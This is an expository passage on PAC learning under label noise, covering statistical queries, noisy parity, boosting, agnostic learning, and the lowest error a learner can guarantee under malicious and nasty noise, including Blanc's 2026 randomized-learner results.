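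The proof shows how to answer the student's questions about correct labels using only noisy ones. Some inputs have the property or lack it whatever their label is, so noise on them does no harm. On the remaining inputs, changing the label changes the answer. Let p₁ be the share of inputs of this sensitive kind, let q be the share of those that appear to have the property under the noisy labels, and let r be the share of all inputs that have it regardless of the label. On the sensitive inputs, a wrong label always turns a yes into a no or a no into a yes. If the true share of yeses among them is s, then q = η + (1 − 2η)s, which is the error identity again. Solving for s gives the correction, which appears in this form in the textbook chapter *Learning in the Presence of Noise*:

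P = p₁ · (q − η)/(1 − 2η) + r.

For the question about complaints without a thank-you, the sensitive inputs are the messages that don't say thank you. Suppose these make up half the mail and the labeler calls 38 percent of them complaints. Then s = (0.38 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.3. Messages that say thank you lack the property whatever their label, so r = 0 and the answer is 0.5 · 0.3 = 0.15, or 15 percent.

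Dividing by 1 − 2η also magnifies sampling error. At η = 0.2, an error of one percentage point in q becomes 1.7 points in s. At η = 0.45 it becomes 10 points, so the student needs about a hundred times as many examples to reach the same accuracy as it would without noise.

The correction also requires the value of η. If the student doesn't know η, it can run the whole algorithm once for each of many closely spaced guesses. One guess will be nearly right and lead to a good hypothesis. To choose among the resulting hypotheses, the student can use Kearns and Li's test and keep the one that disagrees least with fresh noisy examples.

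Kearns found that almost every class then known to be efficiently learnable from correct labels was also learnable from statistical queries. In many cases this gave the first efficient algorithm that could handle noise. In one of his examples, the rule compares a weighted sum of n features with zero, and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. The error of any candidate set of weights is then proportional to its angle from the correct weights. The student asks for the errors of n different candidates, converts them to angles and calculates the correct weights.

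### Parity, the main exception

A parity function outputs 1 when an odd number of the features in some unknown subset are present. With correct labels, parities are easy to learn. Each example gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, and a student can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, the method schools teach for simultaneous equations.

Kearns proved, without relying on any unproven assumption about computation, that no efficient student can learn parities from statistical queries. If one of the 2^n parities is chosen at random, its labels for any two different inputs that each contain at least one feature behave like two independent coin tosses. A percentage over all 2^n inputs is therefore almost the same for nearly every parity. Kearns calculates that its variance across parities is at most 1/2^(n+2). With 100 features and a tolerance of 0.001, one query can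 rule out at most about one parity in 5 · 10^24.

The noisy labels still contain enough information. If all inputs are equally likely, any wrong parity has a true error of exactly 1/2. Putting ε = 1/2 into the sharper bound shows that 740 examples are enough to identify a parity on 100 features, with 99 percent confidence, when 20 percent of the labels are wrong. But ERM would have to find it among 2^100 candidates, and Gaussian elimination no longer works, because it adds examples together and their errors accumulate. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman (2003), in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model*, show that the sum of s noisy labels is correct with probability

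1/2 + (1/2)(1 − 2η)^s.

When each label has a probability η = 0.2 of being wrong, the sum of ten labels modulo 2 is right 50.3 percent of the time. Gaussian elimination on 100 features typically adds about 50 labels together, which reduces the advantage over a coin toss to about 4 in a trillion.

Blum and colleagues found a way to add fewer examples. They divide the features into blocks and look for pairs of examples that match on the whole of the last block. Adding the two examples in a pair cancels that block. They repeat this with the next block until only the first is left, and then look for results that contain a single feature. The label of such a result indicates whether that feature belongs to the parity. Each result is the sum of only about √n/2 original examples, so its label is still correct detectably more often than chance. But matches on large blocks are rare, so the method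 needs a great many examples. Both the number of examples and the running time are 2^O(n/log n), only slightly better than the 2^n of an exhaustive search. The method still settled a question about Kearns's model by showing that some classes are learnable with noise even though statistical queries can't learn them. This happens when the parity can involve only the first few features (about log n · log log n of them), where the algorithm is efficient but statistical queries still fail.

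Progress since then has been slow. According to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026), the best known running time at a constant noise rate is still 2^Θ(n/log n). Researchers conjecture that the problem stays hard even when only about 1/√n of the labels are wrong, which for 10,000 features is 1 percent. When the parity is known to involve only k features, *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) puts the best known time at n^(ck) for a constant c below 1, compared with roughly n^k for trying every subset of k features. Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard, but researchers believe it strongly enough to build on it. For example, *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) derives a hardness result from the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can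 recover the parity.

In 1988 Angluin and Laird asked whether any class is easy to learn from correct labels but hard to learn with a reasonable amount of noise. Parity is the natural candidate for such a class. If the labeler were right 99 percent of the time, a student with unlimited time could learn a parity on 10,000 features from about 17,000 examples, but no known efficient student can do it from any number of examples.

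### Boosting and the noise rate

Without noise, a student can start with a weak learner, an algorithm that only has to do slightly better than guessing. Whatever the distribution of inputs, it produces a hypothesis with true error of at most 1/2 − γ, for some fixed γ above zero. A boosting algorithm runs the weak learner many times on differently weighted versions of the data and combines the resulting hypotheses. Robert Schapire proved that boosting can reach any accuracy when the labels are correct, and asked whether it also works with noise.

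Kalai and Servedio (2005), in *Boosting in the presence of noise*, showed that with random label noise, boosting can reduce error to the noise rate but, in general, not below it. They assume that the weak learner can cope with this noise. They also consider only black-box boosters, which can choose the weak learner's examples and use its hypotheses but can't inspect how it works. All the boosting algorithms they knew of were black-box.

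Their argument starts from a loophole in the definition of a weak learner. If 30 percent of the mail is complaints, the rule "nothing is a complaint" has an error of only 30 percent. A weak learner may return this rule every time, which doesn't help the booster. To get a useful rule, the booster must supply a sample in which about half the messages are complaints.

With noise at 20 percent and complaints at 30 percent, the booster can still do this. It throws away 80 percent of the messages labeled "not a complaint", which leaves equal numbers of real complaints and other messages. Wrong labels are now more common among the other messages than among the complaints, so the booster changes about a third of the "complaint" labels to make the two error rates equal. The weak learner then gets a balanced sample with random noise at a rate of 37 percent, which it can handle. This new noise rate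 rises as complaints become rarer, and it reaches 50 percent when complaints make up only 20 percent of the mail, which equals the original noise rate.

Below that point, filtering by label fails. If complaints make up 15 percent of the mail, correctly labeled complaints are 12 percent of all messages, while messages wrongly labeled as complaints are 17 percent. If the booster keeps only the messages labeled "complaint", fewer than half of them are actually complaints.

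Kalai and Servedio's booster uses the weak learner's hypotheses to split the inputs into groups, and merges groups that have become similar. Once one label in a group is too rare to balance, the booster stops working on that group and gives all of it the more common label. This keeps the final error within any chosen margin above η. They adapted an earlier booster by Yishay Mansour and David McAllester because a single label has little influence on how that booster weights the data. In AdaBoost, a better-known algorithm, a wrong label can give its example exponentially more weight than it should have.

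The proof that no efficient black-box booster can do better uses a weak learner that is as unhelpful as the definition allows. The target is a pseudorandom function that labels slightly less than a share η of all inputs positive, in a pattern that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from chance. Such functions exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert and on which much of cryptography depends. The weak learner has the target built in but returns it only when the sample contains many different inputs, nearly half of them truly positive. Otherwise it returns a table of the inputs that appear many times in the sample, each with its majority label, and answers 0 for everything else. The table stops the booster from balancing the sample with many copies of one positive input. The booster could have made this table itself, so it gains no information about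 the target. Its error therefore stays close to the share of positive inputs, which can be set arbitrarily close to η.

The noise rate is also the labeler's true error. A student that relies on black-box boosting is therefore guaranteed to come close to the labeler's accuracy, but not to beat it by any fixed margin.

A slightly better weak learner removes this barrier. Kalai and Servedio call a learner "okay" if its balanced error, the average of its error rates on truly positive and truly negative examples, is at most 1/2 − γ. The rule "nothing is a complaint" is wrong about every complaint and right about everything else, so its balanced error is exactly 1/2, too high to qualify. With an okay learner, the booster no longer has to balance the sample and can reach any accuracy despite the noise. Without noise, giving a weak learner balanced samples easily turns it into an okay learner, but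 with noise this conversion can fail.

Angluin and Laird's student gets its error below the noise rate, but it knows the concept class and can compare the rules in it directly. A black-box booster has to work for every class and learns about the current one only through the weak learner. In Kalai and Servedio's construction, each class contains one function, so a student that knew the class could output the target without seeing any labels. The barrier also applies only to efficient boosters. Kalai and Servedio point out that, given exponential time, a booster could draw a moderate number of examples, try every possible guess about which labels are wrong, and run an ordinary boosting algorithm on each corrected sample.

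## Nasty noise and adversarial labels, 1992 to 2002: when a student can at best match its labeler

A student can average away random mistakes because they don't depend on what a message contains. The mistakes of the employee who misses sarcasm do depend on it, and in the early 1990s theorists began to study learning with no assumption about how the labels arise. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) named this agnostic learning in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, which adapted a model that David Haussler had published in 1992. Haussler had studied how many examples a student needs, while they mostly studied how much computing time it needs.

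Since there may be no target in C at all, the student aims only to disagree with the labels almost as rarely as the best rule in C does:

disagreement(h) ≤ min { disagreement(c) : c in C } + ε.

ERM achieves this once the sample is large enough to measure every rule's disagreement rate to within ε/2. For the company's conjunctions, with ε = 0.05 and 99 percent confidence, that takes about 21,800 messages, which is also the number Angluin and Laird's bound gives for η = 0. For infinite classes, the number grows in proportion to d/ε².

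If C does contain a target, and the labeler gets a share η of the messages wrong, the target disagrees with a share η of her labels, so ERM's rule disagrees with at most about η of them. But Jabbari, Holte and Zilles point out in *PAC-Learning with General Class Noise Models* that recovering the target is harder, because noise can make two very different rules produce the same labels.

### Two targets, one set of labels

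Suppose a program gives each message an anger score, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. A message is a complaint if it scores at or above some cutoff. The class C has one rule for each possible cutoff. The employee labels every message that scores 0.4 or higher a complaint, but the correct cutoff is either 0.3 or 0.5.

If the true cutoff is 0.3, the labeler is too strict and misses the mild complaints between 0.3 and 0.4. If it is 0.5, she is too lenient and counts the grumbling between 0.4 and 0.5. Either way, her true error is 10 percent and the student receives the same labels.

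| Student's rule | True error if the correct cutoff is 0.3 | True error if the correct cutoff is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.3 | 0% | 20% |
| Cutoff at 0.35 | 5% | 15% |
| Cutoff at 0.4, like the employee | 10% | 10% |
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 20% | 0% |
| Coin toss on every score from 0.3 to 0.5 | 10% | 10% |

Every row adds up to 20 percent, and no rule can have a lower total. The two candidate targets, f₁ and f₂, give opposite labels to the messages between 0.3 and 0.5, so whatever a student answers there is wrong for one of them. Writing err₁ and err₂ for the true error under each target, we get

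err₁(h) + err₂(h) ≥ Pr[f₁(x) ≠ f₂(x)] = 2η.

At least one of the two errors is therefore η or more. This is true for every sample the student might receive, and the samples have the same distribution under both targets. So for one of the targets, the student has a true error of at least η at least half the time. Jabbari and colleagues show more generally that if noise makes two concepts look the same, the student can't tell them apart with any amount of data, and can't guarantee an error below half the distance between them.

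The argument works for any class with two rules that differ on a fraction 2η of the inputs, provided the labeler can agree with each rule on half of that fraction. As with malicious errors, extra computing power doesn't help the student, and here randomization no longer helps either. One reliable label on a message that scores 0.45 would show which rule is correct.

### Copying the labeler

A student that copies the labeler exactly has a true error of η, and in this example no student can guarantee a lower one. If the labeler is a program, the company can get the same error by continuing to run it.

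Otherwise, the student can copy the labeler only if it can learn her rule. In the example this is easy, because her rule is itself a cutoff and ERM will find it. With 20 yes-or-no features there are about a million kinds of message, so a student with enough mail could memorize her answer to each common kind. If she always gives the same answer to the same kind, the student needs to see each kind only once. But if inputs rarely repeat, memorized answers don't help with new ones, and the student needs a hypothesis class that includes something close to her rule. The class that contains the target may not include such a hypothesis.

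A student in that position can do worse than the labeler. Suppose the correct cutoff is 0.5 and the employee applies it, but also labels every message between 0.301 and 0.401 a complaint, perhaps because most of them are about a product she dislikes. Her true error is again 10 percent. The correct cutoff disagrees with 10 percent of her labels, but a cutoff of 0.301 disagrees with only 9.9 percent, those for messages between 0.401 and 0.5. ERM over the class of cutoffs therefore picks 0.301, and its true error is 19.9 percent, almost twice hers.

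It can't get much worse than that. Whenever the student is wrong about a message, either the student disagrees with the labeler or she is wrong too, so

err(h) ≤ disagreement(h) + η ≤ 2η + ε.

A student with a richer set of hypotheses could copy the employee's rule, which divides the scores into four intervals and gives each a single label. Kearns and colleagues showed how to find the best-fitting rule of this kind efficiently with dynamic programming. The student sorts the messages by score. To fit j intervals to the first i messages, it tries every starting point for the last interval and gives that interval its majority label. It then combines this with the best fit of j − 1 intervals to the earlier messages, which it has already calculated and stored. With four intervals, the student reproduces the employee's rule and her 10 percent error.

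A student that has to use a single cutoff can also get down to 10 percent error, by choosing one that fits her labels badly. A cutoff of 0.4 disagrees with 19.8 percent of them, but it is about halfway between 0.301 and 0.5, so it is wrong on only about 10 percent of the mail whichever of those is correct. In general, any two rules that each disagree with at most η of the labels disagree with each other on at most 2η of the examples. Cutoffs lie along a line, so if no single score is very common, a student that knows η can pick the midpoint of all such cutoffs and disagree with each of them on at most η of the examples. Other classes of rules may contain no such midpoint.

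Computation is also harder for richer classes. Kearns and colleagues proved that no efficient student can always find a conjunction that is nearly as good as the best one, unless efficient randomized algorithms exist for all NP problems. Their proof uses set cover again, with one feature for each set. Under a simple labeling rule, a message is a complaint if it lacks at most one feature. For each element of the list, there is a non-complaint that lacks the features of all the sets containing that element, so a conjunction rejects it only by requiring one of those features. For each set, there is a complaint that lacks only that set's feature, so a conjunction wrongly rejects one complaint for each feature it requires. The best conjunction therefore gives the smallest cover. The problem is just as hard if the student knows the labeling rule, so a student could copy the labeler perfectly and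 still be unable to find the best conjunction in a reasonable time.

Their evidence against students that may output any kind of rule is weaker. They consider the rules that Valiant studied in 1985, which join several conjunctions with "or". For any such rule with a moderate number of conjunctions, some single conjunction predicts the labels slightly better than guessing. An efficient agnostic learner for conjunctions would do about as well, and boosting could raise its accuracy as high as desired. Valiant's rules would then be efficiently learnable from correct labels, which Kearns and colleagues thought unlikely.

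### Nasty noise

*PAC Learning with Nasty Noise* (Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz, 1999) gave the adversary more freedom than an agnostic labeler has, because the adversary picks its errors after seeing the whole correct sample. The adversary also knows the target, the distribution and the learning algorithm.

An adversary can do more damage if it chooses which examples to corrupt. Suppose η = 0.2 and the button message now makes up 40 percent of the mail, or about 400 examples in a sample of 1,000. A malicious adversary gets a random fifth of the sample, which leaves about 320 button messages with the correct label. Even if it replaces all 200 of its examples with mislabeled button messages, the correct label still has a majority. A nasty adversary can use all 200 of its changes on the button messages, so the student sees about 200 copies with each label.

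No deterministic hypothesis can guarantee a true error below 2η. The proof uses the same two rules as the proof for malicious noise, which disagree only on the input v, but v now has probability 2η. For each copy of v in the sample, the adversary tosses a fair coin and reverses the label if it comes up heads. Each example has a 2η chance of being v and then a 1/2 chance of being changed, so the number of changes follows Bin(m, η), as the model requires. Under either target, the labels on v are fair coin tosses. The student must choose one label for v, and for at least one of the targets it will choose the wrong one at least half the time. Its true error is then 2η, or 40 percent in the example.

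Blanc finds this bound unsatisfactory because the adversary labels v at random while the student has to give a fixed answer. A student that tossed a coin for every button message would be wrong on half of them, so its error would be only η. It took until 2026 to establish how much coin tosses help in general.

The adversary in the proof inserts no inputs, and it could have decided to set the labels on v by coin toss before seeing the sample. The bound of 2η therefore also holds for nasty classification noise, the label-only variant that Bshouty and colleagues defined, and for agnostic noise with a randomized labeler. The adversary must, however, be free to concentrate its errors on v. It lacks that freedom under the label-only version of malicious noise, and Diochnos shows that ERM then needs no more examples than it does with random label noise.

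The proof also does not apply to a labeler who always gives the same message the same label. If the button message makes up 40 percent of the mail and such a labeler is wrong on only 20 percent, she must be labeling the button message correctly. The argument with two cutoffs does apply to her, but it gives a floor of η rather than 2η.

ERM also achieves error 2η under nasty noise, up to a small margin. Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit*, explain why by counting mistakes on the original, correct sample. Say the adversary replaces 200 of 1,000 examples, so η = 0.2. The target disagrees with at most those 200, and ERM picks the rule with the fewest disagreements, so its rule also disagrees with at most 200. In the worst case, all 200 are examples the adversary left alone, and the rule is also wrong on all 200 originals the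 adversary removed. It then makes 400 mistakes on the correct sample, a share of 2η. The correct examples were drawn independently at random, so with enough of them, the rule's true error is close to its share of mistakes on that sample.

For the company's conjunctions, the same 21,800 messages are enough to bring the true error within 5 percentage points of 2η, with 99 percent confidence. Bshouty and colleagues' general result covers every class of finite VC dimension, with a sample size polynomial in the inverse of the margin above 2η. They warn that the algorithm may not be efficient, but they also found a fairly wide family of classes that a student can learn efficiently despite nasty noise.

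The table compares the lowest errors that a deterministic hypothesis can guarantee.

| Noise rate η | Malicious noise, η/(1 − η) | Nasty noise, 2η |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01% | 2% |
| 5% | 5.3% | 10% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 20% | 25% | 40% |
| 25% | 33.3% | 50% |

At low noise rates, an adversary that can choose which examples to corrupt can force almost twice as much error. At a noise rate of 25 percent, the student can no longer guarantee better accuracy than guessing.

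### Three labelers with the same error rate

Both limits, η and 2η, concern what a student can guarantee against every labeler with a given error rate. A particular labeler may be much easier to beat. Even in the example with two cutoffs, a student that settles on 0.35 beats the employee if the correct cutoff is 0.3, though it can't tell from her labels that 0.35 is a good choice.

A student can beat some labelers without luck. Suppose the correct cutoff is 0.5 and the employee applies it, but reverses her answer in 100 narrow bands of scores, each 0.001 wide, starting at 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on. She is again wrong on 10 percent of the mail, and she makes the same mistakes every time. A cutoff of 0.501 matches her errors in the band that starts at 0.5, but moving it to match another band would mean disagreeing with all her correct labels in between. ERM therefore picks 0.501, which is wrong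 on only 0.1 percent of the mail.

With a correct cutoff of 0.5 and unlimited data, ERM over the class of cutoffs gives these results:

| Employee's mistakes (10% of the mail in each case) | Cutoff that ERM picks | Disagreement with her labels | Student's true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 0.4 as the cutoff | 0.4 | 0% | 10% |
| Also accepts everything from 0.301 to 0.401 | 0.301 | 9.9% | 19.9% |
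| Reverses 100 narrow bands | 0.501 | 9.9% | 0.1% |

All three employees are agnostic labelers with η = 0.1, and a weak model with 10 percent error could resemble any of them. The student's error rate is the same as the first employee's, twice the second's and a hundredth of the third's. The student disagrees with the second and third employees equally often, so its disagreement rate can't be used to tell those two cases apart.

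The student can work out how wrong its answer could be by looking at the other rules in the class. If it knows that the target is a cutoff and that the labeler is wrong on at most 10 percent of the mail, the target must be a cutoff that disagrees with at most 10 percent of her labels. With the narrow bands, only cutoffs from 0.5 to 0.502 pass this test, so the student knows that its true error is at most 0.1 percent and that it has beaten her. With the single wide band, 0.5 passes as well as the cutoffs from 0.3 to 0.302, so the student knows that its answer could be wrong on a fifth of the mail. When she uses 0.4, every cutoff from 0.3 to 0.5 passes.

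## The lowest error a student can guarantee: a question open from 1999 to 2026

The error limits of η/(1 − η) under malicious noise and 2η under nasty noise apply to a student that always gives the same answer to the same input, even a common one such as the button message. How much a student could reduce its error by randomizing its answers was an open question from 1999 until April 2026.

In the malicious example, the noise rate is 20 percent, the button message makes up a quarter of the real mail, and the sample contains 200 copies of it with each label. A student that always answers "complaint" has an error of either 0 or 25 percent, depending on which rule is true. A student that tosses a fair coin for each button message gets half of them wrong under either rule, so its error is 12.5 percent. No student can do better under both rules, because its two errors always add up to 25 percent.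 In general, the coin toss halves the worst-case error to

½ · η/(1 − η).

The student has to toss a new coin for every message. If it tossed one coin at the end of training and kept the result, its error would still average 12.5 percent over many training runs. But in half of those runs the error would be 25 percent, and a PAC guarantee has to hold in nearly all of them.

Kearns and Li overlooked this when they extended their results to hypotheses that toss coins. Their proof uses inputs with probability ε, and they assume that any hypothesis that fails on one of them has an error of at least ε. A coin toss fails on such an input only half the time, so its error is ε/2 whichever target is true. To raise that error to ε, the adversary needs an input with probability 2ε, and splitting the labels evenly there takes a noise rate of 2ε/(1 + 2ε). The tolerable noise rate is still proportional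 to ε, but the constant was wrong by a factor of up to two.

A student that tosses coins could just as well report probabilities, such as "50 percent likely to be a complaint". Blanc compares this to a weather forecast, which is more useful as a probability than as a yes or no.

### The gap that remained in 1999

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that no student can guarantee an error below ½ · η/(1 − η). They also found a student that gets arbitrarily close to this bound, but it needs more examples than there are possible inputs. With 20 yes-or-no features, it needs more than a million messages, and each extra feature doubles the number.

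A sample that large lets the student consider each kind of message separately. Suppose one kind appears 300 times with the label "complaint" and 200 times with the label "not a complaint". To reach the floor, the student may make at most one mistake on an honest example for every two examples the adversary inserted. If "complaint" is correct, the adversary inserted 200 copies, so the student may get 100 of the 300 honest copies wrong and must answer "complaint" at least 67 percent of the time. If "not a complaint" is correct, the adversary inserted 300 copies, so the student may get 150 of the 200 honest copies wrong and can answer "complaint" at most 75 percent of the time. Answering "complaint" with any probability between 67 and 75 percent therefore works in both cases.

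If the student has a copies of one label and b of the other, it must predict the first label with a probability between 1 − b/(2a) and a/(2b). Such a probability always exists, because the lower limit could exceed the upper one only if (a − b)² were negative. When a = b, both limits are 1/2, so the student has to toss a fair coin.

This doesn't work if most messages appear only once, because the student then has to rely on the concept class to generalize. With a sample proportional to the VC dimension, the best error Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues could guarantee was about 6/7 · η/(1 − η). This is below the noise rate η only when η is less than 1/7. At a noise rate of 20 percent, it is 21.4 percent. The student also had to solve what they called a "challenging combinatorial problem", and Blanc sees no efficient way to do this even with an ERM oracle. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues asked whether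 a student could reach the floor with a reasonable sample, and said the question did not seem easy to answer.

### How Blanc's student reaches the floor

Blanc found a student that does this for every concept class of finite VC dimension. The student applies the rule of one mistake per two insertions to the whole sample at once, without knowing which examples the adversary inserted.

Write the two labels as +1 and −1, and let h(x) be a number between −1 and 1. The student answers +1 with probability (1 + h(x))/2, so h(x) = 0 is a fair coin toss. For each rule c in the class, Blanc defines a loss:

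ℓ(c, h) = average over the sample of [ c(x)·y·(2 − h(x)·y) − h(x)·y ].

If c agrees with the label y, the expression in brackets is four times the probability that the student's answer differs from y. If c disagrees, it is −2, whatever the student does. So ℓ(c, h) is at most zero exactly when the student's expected number of mistakes on the examples where c agrees with the label is at most half the number of examples where c disagrees.

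The target contradicts only examples the adversary inserted, which make up about a fraction η of the sample. If the loss for the target is at most zero, the student's mistakes on honest examples are at most η/2 of the sample. Honest examples make up 1 − η of the sample, so the student's error on them is at most ½ · η/(1 − η). The target is unknown, so the student looks for an h whose loss is at most zero for every rule in the class.

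Such an h exists by the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928 for two-player games. In this game, an opponent picks a rule c, perhaps at random, and the student picks h to keep the loss low. The theorem applies because the loss is linear in h. If the student has a good reply to every way of randomizing over rules, some single h is good against every rule. The replies are much easier to find than that single h, because the student can adapt each one to the opponent's probabilities.

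For a given input, let t be the average of the rules' answers, weighted by those probabilities. The student's reply is h(x) = g(t), where g can be any function that satisfies

2t/(1 + t) ≤ g(t) ≤ 2t/(1 − t).

These are the same limits as in the calculation with 300 and 200 labels, but they now depend on the rules' weighted predictions instead of the labels. If 60 percent of the weight is on rules that predict "complaint", the student must predict "complaint" between 67 and 75 percent of the time.

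A student who follows one rule drawn at random would say "complaint" only 60 percent of the time, which is not often enough. A majority vote of several randomly drawn rules favors the more popular answer more strongly. Near an even split, the student has to double the more popular answer's lead, and seven is the smallest odd number of rules that can do so. Seven rules slightly more than double the lead, so Blanc's student takes a majority vote of seven with probability 16/19 and follows a single random rule otherwise.

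| Weight of rules saying "complaint" | How often the student may say "complaint" | One random rule | Blanc's mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 59.1% to 61.1% | 55% | 59.9% |
| 60% | 66.7% to 75% | 60% | 69.3% |
| 75% | 83.3% to 100% | 75% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 94.4% to 100% | 90% | 98.2% |

Other functions g would satisfy the limits, but majorities of seven are simple. Their VC dimension is at most a constant times d, so their performance on a moderate sample carries over to new messages. Coming within ε of the floor takes on the order of d/ε² examples. A student that accepts an error of 0.51 · η/(1 − η) + ε, just above the floor, needs only about d/ε, up to logarithmic factors.

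The student can also find h efficiently if it has an ERM oracle. It keeps a weighted list of rules, starting with any one rule. In each round, it computes its current h and uses the oracle to find the rule with the highest loss. This is an ordinary ERM problem with weighted examples, where the weights range from 1 for examples the student always gets right to 3 for those it always gets wrong. If the highest loss is nearly zero, the student stops. Otherwise it adds the new rule to the list, with a weight that shrinks from round to round. The process ends after about 1/ε rounds. Blanc simplified an earlier proof of this after ChatGPT-5 suggested a connection to the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimization method from 1956.

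### Why the student must leave the concept class

ERM always outputs a rule from the class C, while Blanc's student may combine seven rules into one that isn't in C. Blanc proved that a student restricted to rules from C, or to random choices among them, can't reach any of the optimal error rates.

Suppose the company receives five different messages, and each rule in C calls exactly one of them a complaint. All five are equally common in the training sample, and all are labeled "not a complaint". The malicious noise rate is 20 percent. One explanation is that the real mail consists only of the four messages that are not complaints, and that the adversary inserted every copy of the complaint with the wrong label.

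Any of the five could be the missing message. A student that always answers "not a complaint" makes no mistakes, whichever it is. But a student that must use a rule from C has to call one of the five a complaint, even if it picks the rule at random. If the adversary chooses the target to make this hard, the student picks the missing message with probability at most 1/5. Otherwise it mislabels a message that makes up a quarter of the mail. Its error is therefore at least 4/5 · 1/4, or 20 percent, while Blanc's student guarantees 12.5 percent.

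A majority vote solves the problem. Any three different rules in C flag three different messages, so no message gets more than one vote and the majority vote flags none.

### Nasty noise when the distribution is unknown

Before 2026, the lowest error a student could guarantee under nasty noise was known only to be between η and 2η. Bshouty and colleagues had shown that no student can guarantee an error below η, and ERM achieves 2η. Blanc proved that the lowest error a student can guarantee is 3η/2.

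The student for malicious noise reaches this error without any changes. Its mistakes on the examples the adversary left alone still make up at most η/2 of the sample. In the worst case, it is also wrong on every original the adversary removed, which adds η. Each corruption can therefore add one and a half mistakes, half for the example the adversary put in and one for the example it took out.

To show that no student can do better, Blanc constructed a case in which both sources of error are present. Suppose the company receives 1,000 different messages, and the concept class can label them in every possible way, so knowing the label of one message doesn't help the student predict the others. Two of the messages, R and W, each make up about 20 percent of the real mail. The other 998 share the remaining 60 percent equally. A sample of a million contains about 200,000 copies each of R and W,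 and about 600 copies of each of the other messages.

At a noise rate of 20 percent, the adversary can change every copy of W. It turns almost all of them into copies of R with the wrong label and leaves about 600 as copies of W with their labels reversed.

The student now sees about 400,000 copies of R, half with each label. Each of the other 999 messages appears about 600 times, always with the same label. One of them is W, which has the wrong label and really makes up a fifth of the mail, but the student can't tell from the sample which one it is.

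On R, which is 20 percent of the mail, the student can only guess at random, so it gets half of R wrong, or 10 percent of all mail. On the rest, it does best to trust the labels, which are correct for 60 percent of all mail and wrong for W, the other 20 percent. Its total error is 30 percent, or 3η/2.

Distrusting the labels would cause more errors than it prevents as long as the ordinary messages, which make up 1 − 2η of the mail, outweigh W. They no longer do when η exceeds 1/3. By then the floor is 50 percent, which the student could match by tossing a coin for every message.

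The argument needs enough possible messages to make W hard to identify, so for a class of VC dimension d, it gives a lower bound of 3η/2 minus a term of order 1/d.

### Nasty noise when the distribution is known

The adversary's plan fails if the student knows the distribution of the real mail. The student would expect 200,000 copies of W and find only 600, so it would not trust the label on W. It would toss a coin on both W and R, get half of each wrong, and have an error of 20 percent. Blanc proved that for every known distribution, some student can get its error within any margin ε of η.

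For each rule c, this student estimates how many examples the adversary must have changed if c were the target. The evidence is the labels that contradict c and any group of messages that is more common in the sample than in the real mail. The student takes the share of examples that contradict c or belong to the group, then subtracts the group's share of the real mail. Say c contradicts 5 percent of the labels, and messages about refunds make up 30 percent of the sample but 20 percent of the real mail. If none of the contradictions are in the refund group, the adversary must have changed about 15 percent of the examples (35 minus 20) for c to be the target.

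The student tries a family of such groups and keeps the highest estimate for each c. It then looks for a hypothesis whose distance from every c is at most the estimate for that c. The minimax theorem again guarantees that one exists, up to a small margin. For the target, the estimate can't be much above the adversary's actual share, so the student's error is at most about η.

It needs on the order of d/ε² labeled examples. Instead of a complete description of the distribution, it can use about d/ε⁴ uncorrupted, unlabeled messages, up to logarithmic factors. A company with a large archive of unlabeled mail could easily supply these, but only if the adversary hasn't tampered with the archive.

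Unlike Blanc's other students, this one has no known efficient version, even with an ERM oracle. Whether one exists was still an open problem in April 2026.

### Adversarial labels

When the adversary can change only the labels, the inputs in the sample still represent the real mail. The lowest error a student can guarantee is again η, for both agnostic noise and nasty classification noise.

A student can always get halfway between two candidate rules by tossing a coin wherever they disagree, even if the concept class contains no such rule. With the employee who also accepts every score from 0.301 to 0.401, the student would toss a coin for scores between 0.301 and 0.5. It would be wrong on about 10 percent of the mail whether the correct cutoff is 0.301 or 0.5, while ERM was wrong on 19.9 percent.

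With more than two candidates, the student looks for a hypothesis whose distance from every rule c is at most the share of labels that c contradicts, plus ε. The student's error is then at most η + ε whichever rule is the target, and the student doesn't need to know η. Blanc showed that this condition is equivalent to multiaccuracy, a fairness standard that other researchers had proposed. When the class includes membership in certain groups of people, multiaccuracy requires the average prediction for each group to be close to that group's average label.

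Blanc's student can match the labeler's accuracy without learning her rule. It needs on the order of d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors, and about 1/ε² calls to the ERM oracle. Here d is the VC dimension of the class that contains the target, so the number of examples doesn't depend on how complicated the labeler's rule is. For an error of 1.01η + ε, about d/ε examples are enough.

### Comparing the floors

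At a noise rate of 20 percent, the lowest errors that a student can guarantee are:

| Noise model | Fixed answers | Coin tosses allowed | Formula with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 25% | 12.5% | ½ · η/(1 − η) |
| Nasty, distribution unknown | 40% | 30% | 3η/2 |
| Nasty, distribution known | 40% | 20% | η |
| Adversarial labels | 40% | 20% | η |

The lowest error a student can guarantee is below the noise rate only when the noise is malicious and the student can toss coins. A malicious adversary can't remove honest examples, so to split the labels on the button message evenly, it must add as many fakes as there are honest copies. The student then gets half of the honest copies wrong, which is half as many as the adversary added. An adversary that changes labels can get the same split by reversing half the copies, so the student gets as many wrong as the adversary changed.

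A weak model that answers questions chosen by someone else belongs in the last row. Without further assumptions about the weak model's errors, we can guarantee that a student will match its accuracy to within a small margin, but not that the student will do better.

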